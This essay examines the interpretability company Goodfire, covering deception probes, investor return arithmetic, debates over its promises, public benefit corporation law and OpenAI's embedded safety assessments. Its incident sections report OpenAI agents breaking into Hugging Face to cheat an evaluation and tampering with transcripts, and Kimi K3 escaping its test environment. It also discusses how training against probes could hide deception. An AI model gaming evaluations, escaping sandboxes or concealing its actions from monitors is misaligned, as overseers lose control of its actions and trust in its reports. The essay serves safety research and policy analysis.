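The software carries over most easily. Goodfire's tools for collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model have to handle long reasoning and models that use other programs, whatever the researcher is studying. A team looking for deception in Kimi can use the same data as a team trying to make it a better programmer.

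Probes that need little compute can also be used to detect deception, if they read the model under suspicion and not a smaller one beside it. Much of the practical experience carries over too, because both uses require someone to choose a threshold, run the probe on long conversations without slowing the model down, send alarms to the right people and notice when a model update has broken the monitor. Deception researchers also share Rakuten's problem of moving from invented examples to real ones, but Rakuten, unlike them, had real messages in which people could mark the personal data and count what each probe had missed.

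An example from OpenAI comes closer to the safety researchers' concerns. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traced this kind of change to features for a "misaligned persona", which became more active in the altered models. Strengthening the most important of these features made a model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. Both safety researchers and businesses that adapt models to their own data would want a warning of this change. But the altered model gave its bad advice openly, so the researchers could compare the features with what it wrote.

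The labels for deception don't carry over from any of this work. Nor does anything that would let a developer say that deception is absent. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses, and it finds none in 10,000 independent tests. A standard rule of thumb then puts the highest plausible rate of deception, with 95% confidence, at

3 ÷ (10,000 × 0.95) ≈ 0.03%

About 300 deceptive responses in a million conversations would be an excellent rate for most products, but a model with a hidden objective may need only one opportunity to act on it. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the 95% measured on staged deception holds for real deception. Both assumptions are in doubt for a model with a hidden objective.

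A customer rarely needs such a guarantee. Rakuten gains from every address the filter removes, even if the filter misses a few. When Rakuten finds a mistake, it can improve the filter. Developers deciding whether to trust a very powerful model want to know about the mistakes they can't see.

### Did the incidents of 2026 bring the two closer?

The agent incidents of 2026 gave more businesses a reason to care about models that act against instructions. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire says the models involved also tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. That is strategic deception by the usual definition, even if the aim was only a better score. The incident was also expensive and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

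The problem also occurs in Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. It left its testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. It used a mistake in the setup to reach the internet and found the solution to its task on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It didn't break into anything, but a business running Kimi K3 still has some reason to want the monitors Goodfire sells for it.

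Other companies have started selling protection too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a service that looks for suspicious patterns across several requests, each of which may appear harmless alone. It can flag users who misuse Claude and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. The business using the service keeps the conversations in its own cloud storage. Paying customers and safety researchers want almost the same warnings in this case. But the service analyses conversations and Snowflake's detector analyses records of actions, and neither account mentions activations. The incidents have increased demand for monitoring in general, and interpretability tools have to compete with methods that use only what an agent writes and does.

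OpenAI is the clearest case of new demand for interpretability. While its staff were trying to understand the breaches that summer, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information. The talks about buying the company did not lead to a deal. IT之家's Chinese account of that report, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that Goodfire's managers saw more long-term value in staying independent and selling to several AI developers. It also describes Goodfire's new work at OpenAI as "model forensics", or examining a model's internal computations for known risks and unexpected behaviour during training.

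That work is part of a programme in which four outside organisations assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names the other three as Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs, for debugging and alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the primary audience for this analysis is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

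Apollo was given the question of whether a model is secretly working against its developer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo's team of six will examine over four months: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Only the last claim is directly about detection, and it may depend as much on the chain of thought as on activations. To test that claim, Apollo can use training data, checkpoints from different stages of training, and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged.

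Goodfire's assignment could still help with Apollo's. A team that watches a model's internals throughout training might see the first signs of an aim that the finished model conceals, and no earlier customer has offered such access. OpenAI also has far more reason than Rakuten to pay for research on deception. But its researchers need to finish a model, and a tool for diagnosing problems in a training run will be useful to them every day. To help with Apollo's assignment, Goodfire would have to use some of its access for work on planted objectives and for checks that don't help finish the model. OpenAI, unlike most of Goodfire's customers, might have good reason to request this work.

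## What do investors expect, and what holds a company to its promises?

Goodfire's researchers could spend some time at OpenAI looking for concealed aims in its models, even if that doesn't help OpenAI finish a model. Whether they do will depend partly on Goodfire's shareholders, who have put about $207 million into the company and expect much more back. Goodfire's founders have made promises about what the company won't do, and the most important are those it could make money by breaking.

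### What the money was for

| Date | Raised | Lead investor | What Goodfire was offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Tools for finding and correcting faults inside models |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | More research, and the steering platform Ember |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Intentional design, scientific discovery and basic research |

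The last round valued the company at $1.25 billion, and Goodfire appears not to have raised more by late November 2026.

In the first funding round, the founders talked about the cost of computing and the discipline of having customers, while Lightspeed talked about owning a layer of the AI industry. Dataconomy (2025) reported that money from the second round would expand Goodfire's research and develop Ember. Anthropic invested $1 million in that round, according to IT之家. Dario Amodei presented the investment as a sign of how much Anthropic valued turning opaque networks into systems that people can understand and control. A month earlier, Goodfire had said its mission was to "deeply understand and thoughtfully design superintelligent AI", a goal far beyond Ember's feature editing.

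Goodfire withdrew Ember's interface in the same month that it announced the third round, ten months after raising money partly to build it, so investors may have been backing the team more than any product. Glein, Tu and Sirenko of DFJ Growth, which joined the third round, call Goodfire "the center of gravity for interpretability" and name the well-known researchers it has hired. They hope interpretability will let people debug, test, monitor, version and patch AI models. Software companies already do these things with ordinary programs, and an auditor looking for deception would want to do some of them too.

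Goodfire gave more weight to alignment in its own announcement, which called it "nonnegotiable" as models grow more powerful. It also said it partners with teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems". All these statements were meant for the public, so they are better evidence of how each party wanted to present the investment than of what return it expected.

### What a tenfold return would take

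Most startups fail, so venture investors look for companies that could repay the investment many times over. Suppose a fund puts equal sums into ten startups. If nine return nothing and the other returns ten times what the fund put in, the fund only breaks even. Investors who join late, when a company is already worth a billion dollars, take less risk and may accept a smaller gain.

For those who bought shares in February 2026, and ignoring dilution, a tenfold gain needs a company worth

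10 × $1.25 billion = $12.5 billion

If a buyer would pay ten times yearly revenue, Goodfire would need $1.25 billion in yearly revenue to sell for $12.5 billion. If later investors diluted the existing shares to 70% of the company, the whole company would have to be worth about $17.9 billion for those shares to be worth the same amount.

The table shows what it would take to reach $1.25 billion a year in each of five markets. Goodfire has reportedly charged the first two prices, and the other three are guesses to give a sense of scale.

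| Market | Price | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| Silico subscriptions | $12,000 per user per year | About 104,000 users |
| Research contracts | $1 million a year each | 1,250 contracts |
| Monitoring | 1% of what customers spend on running models | $125 billion of spending |
| Drug discovery | 2% of sales | $62.5 billion of drug sales a year |
| Frontier developers | $250 million a year each | 5 customers |

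Research contracts would be hard to expand that far. If each contract took two researchers, Goodfire would need 2,500 researchers, and experienced ones are scarce. Silico partly addresses this problem. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes it as an agent that plans experiments, runs them across many machines and returns results that people can inspect. But to reach 104,000 users, it would have to become a standard tool for people who train or adapt models.

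Monitoring has a large potential market, but much of a probe's appeal is its low running cost, which limits what Goodfire can charge. Drug discovery could pay very well, but no single drug earns $62.5 billion in a year, and a new drug usually takes a decade or more to reach patients. Goodfire could combine several of these markets without needing to dominate any of them. Still, the shortest route would be five contracts with frontier developers, if five such customers existed and were willing to pay.

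Investors can also make money if the company is sold before it has much revenue. The Information reported a price of $5 billion from the talks with OpenAI, which would have given the February investors four times their money within a year. If Goodfire turned down such a price, an investor who wants a 30% annual return would need the company to be worth about $18.6 billion five years later to do as well as by selling.

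### Habryka and McGrath on who will pay

In February 2026, soon after Goodfire announced the funding round and published Tom McGrath's essay on intentional design, Oliver Habryka said he could not see where investors expected more than $1.2 billion of future profits to come from, if not from helping to train frontier models. Neel Nanda was somewhat confused about this too, but he thought that reliable scientific discoveries might be lucrative, as might a product for customers who use open-weight models or train their own. He also thought that investors sometimes make very speculative bets on exciting technology, and that Golden Gate Claude had impressed many of them, but he would have guessed that a company needed a better business plan than that by its third round.

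In an online discussion with Habryka, McGrath wrote that he would endorse intentional design in a frontier training run only if researchers found a strong solution to the problem of training and testing with the same tools. Habryka called this a substantial update, because he had thought Goodfire meant to sell the methods to frontier developers almost at once. McGrath also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that keeps making itself more capable. Habryka thanked him but asked how Goodfire could keep that promise while serving the leading AI companies, which had all said they were aiming to build such AI within two or three years.

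McGrath answered that the leading developers were highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers because they are "terrible customers". There are very few of them, and each would want exclusive use of the technology, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. A deal that large would give the developer a strong reason to build the technology itself, and it probably could, since the work is close to what it already does best. The most useful methods would also probably require big changes to the developer's training software, and Goodfire could hardly help with those without revealing its secrets.

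Habryka accepted the point about secrets but doubted that the changes would be so big, since a developer could simply add a probe's score to the reward late in training. He also thought McGrath's reasons made an acquisition more likely, because a buyer that owns the supplier doesn't have to worry about exclusivity or the supplier's secrets. He expected Goodfire to begin with a partnership or some sales to a frontier developer and then sell itself, a plan that has worked well for other machine-learning startups.

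McGrath had himself raised the question of why Goodfire didn't simply promise to have no leading developers as customers. He gave three exceptions that he wanted to keep open:

- Goodfire might sell tools for monitoring finished models, which he considered almost certainly harmless.
- It might find a training method that met a very high standard of safety, and such a method would be worthless unless developers used it when it counted.
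- It might develop methods that help with alignment and make models only slightly more capable, such as reducing hallucinations or controlling what a model learns from people's preferences.

McGrath admitted that he hadn't worked out how a safe training method would reach the developers who needed it. This is a fair reason for refusing a blanket ban, which would also keep a good method away from the most dangerous models. But the third exception is wide. Goodfire's main published experiment in training with interpretability was about hallucinations, so under this exception it could sell a frontier developer a version of the method that critics worry about. McGrath said his earlier cautions applied here too, but Goodfire would decide for itself whether it had met them.

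Habryka also objected that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promise not to criticise the company, and that some of these were secret. He thought people should study the risks of training with interpretability, but said the agreements made it hard to trust Goodfire to respond to the findings. McGrath called this fair. He declined to discuss details but said the agreements were no longer in Goodfire's default paperwork. He understood that he would lose some trust because of this and hoped the company would earn it back through its future actions.

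His reply doesn't make clear whether people who had already signed are now free to speak. That matters more than the new paperwork, because people who were there when Goodfire made its promises are best placed to say whether it has kept them. OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2024 and told former employees that it would release them from such terms. Goodfire could easily do the same.

### How the predictions turned out

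By November 2026 Goodfire was working inside OpenAI. Habryka's prediction was partly right, since the companies had begun a partnership and OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire, but so far he was wrong about the sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly stayed independent so they could sell to several AI developers, which is in some tension with McGrath's view of the leading developers as customers.

The work fits McGrath's exceptions fairly well, because much of it is monitoring. But it also includes debugging models while they train, which goes further than monitoring a finished model. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. Whether the work is consistent with the promise about superintelligence depends on how one reads the promise. Under Habryka's reading, helping any developer that aims to build superintelligence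 breaks it. A narrower reading would let Goodfire debug OpenAI's training runs for years, as long as Goodfire itself didn't work on the self-improvement.

The talks also put a commercial value on basic research. Sam Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Basic research can therefore raise a company's price even if no customer has ordered it. This gives investors some reason to fund it and the company some reason to publish whatever will impress a buyer.

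### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where most venture-funded American startups incorporate, that status gives a company's mission less legal protection than the name suggests.

Delaware's General Corporation Law requires such a company to name at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The law doesn't set how much weight each should get. If the directors are well informed and have no personal conflict of interest, a court will accept their decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have made it.

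Public benefit status lets directors put safety ahead of profit but seldom forces them to. Suppose a company has named "the safe development of AI" as its public benefit and must choose between two contracts. One pays $50 million for a tool that trains chatbots to stop showing signs of dishonesty, and the other pays $2 million for experiments on planted objectives. The directors could choose the first because it makes chatbots safer and pays for later research. They could also choose the second, a choice that might be hard to defend to shareholders in an ordinary company.

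Enforcement is weaker still, because only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. The directors owe no legal duty to the public or to the intended beneficiaries, so a user or a safety organisation can't sue. A 2% stake in Goodfire was worth about $25 million at its last valuation. Anthropic's $1 million can't have bought 2% of a company that was raising $50 million in the same round, so Anthropic couldn't sue on its own unless it has bought more shares since. The shareholders most likely to reach the threshold are founders and venture funds, who gain when the company chooses profit.

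The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit. It doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it, unless its own rules require this.

An ordinary Delaware company that puts itself up for sale for cash generally has to seek the best price, but the directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public benefit and accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer. They can also take the highest bid, though, and shareholders have to approve most sales. Since 2020, a simple majority of shares has been enough to drop the public benefit form, unless the company's certificate requires a larger one. If OpenAI had bought all of Goodfire, it could have kept the form with little risk of being held to it, because OpenAI would have been the only shareholder with the right to sue.

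### Two promises that companies revised

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, and a trust whose members own no shares in the company can elect some of its directors. Anthropic had also promised, in a published policy, to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

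A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one developer may do little good if a less careful rival takes its place. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge. The disadvantages of keeping it had since become more obvious, and neither the company's legal form nor its trust prevented the revision.

Goodfire could face the same argument. McGrath won't endorse intentional design in frontier training until researchers solve the problem of testing. If a competitor started selling a cruder version to frontier developers, Goodfire's managers could reason that developers were going to train on internals anyway and might as well use the better method. They might be right, but McGrath's condition would be a weak safeguard if Goodfire dropped it as soon as a competitor ignored it.

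In September 2026 Altman pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, but the terms the company announced in November were much narrower, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired after he worked with earlier evaluators, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

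### What could make promises harder to break

Goodfire could publicly promise to serve no leading AI companies, a promise McGrath declined to make. Outsiders could easily check it, because a large partnership is hard to hide, but it would have ruled out the work at OpenAI, which gives interpretability researchers a rare view of a frontier training run. Goodfire could avoid this problem by limiting uses instead. It could sell developers monitors under a contract that forbids using the monitors' scores as a training signal. But outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a customer obeyed, and Goodfire would have to enforce the term against a company that pays it.

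Either kind of limit would be a stronger commitment if it were written into the certificate of incorporation and could be removed only by a vote of, say, 90% of the shares. The founders or a few employees could then block a change. They would also give up the power to respond if the limit turned out to be a mistake, and investors might pay less for the shares. If an investor objected to such a rule, outsiders would at least learn something about how that investor expected to make money.

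Outside audits could check whether a company keeps its limits and whether its detectors still work after training, but much depends on the terms. Under OpenAI's programme, the company can refuse to give Apollo Research information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

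Apollo did secure one valuable right. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research says it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It can also say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers can judge how much a favourable report is worth. Mother Jones considers Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, and says the company promises only "deep access" without explaining what that means. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is at least as much a consultant as an auditor.

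Goodfire's other ties make independence harder. A competitor of OpenAI owns shares in Goodfire, and OpenAI itself considered buying the company. OpenAI's published protocols sensibly include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but an assessor hoping for a larger contract or a better offer may soften its findings without breaking any rule.

Time is also a problem, even for an auditor with no such ties. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days in total at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. More access would not have helped much without more people to review the material.

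Researchers who can study a model without permission don't have to negotiate terms. Goodfire did some of its work this way, using models from Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its training data and software along with its models' parameters. Before running the full training, Goodfire's researchers predicted how the model's behaviour would change. They also traced a decline in safety to individual training examples and tested ways to reduce it without losing improvements elsewhere. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat such a study, and could use the same open models to find out whether training against a probe hides deception.

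Even with open tools, outsiders depend on developers for access to the most capable models, where a method might work differently. Publishing a detector also lets every developer train models against it. A company can't give away all its best methods and still meet its investors' expectations, so it will tend to release the tools it no longer needs to sell. Goodfire published its autoencoders for Llama but has said much less about intentional design.

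Nonprofits don't have shareholders expecting a tenfold return. The law also protects their purpose better, because a state attorney general can generally go to court if a charity misuses its assets, whereas nobody outside a public benefit corporation can sue over its stated benefit. But nonprofits depend on a few donors. Most of the money that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted came from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. If the couple's priorities change, many safety organisations will lose their main source of income at the same time. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 showed how suddenly funding can disappear. Researchers may also avoid conclusions that would annoy a donor they can't replace, much as a startup avoids annoying a large customer.

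The sums are also smaller. A laboratory with 50 staff, at $400,000 each for pay and computing, would cost $20 million a year. That is half what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on all 21 of its technical research areas in 2025. A government could easily afford it and keep paying for decades, but public agencies hire slowly, pay researchers far less than AI companies, and change direction after elections.

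Commercial money could pay for some of the work that customers don't order, provided the company doesn't choose who does it. If Goodfire had given 1% of its last round to an independent fund for testing interpretability tools, the $1.5 million would have covered five of Schmidt Sciences' smallest grants or one of its largest. Researchers paid by the fund could have tested Goodfire's detectors and published the results, even if they lowered the company's share price.
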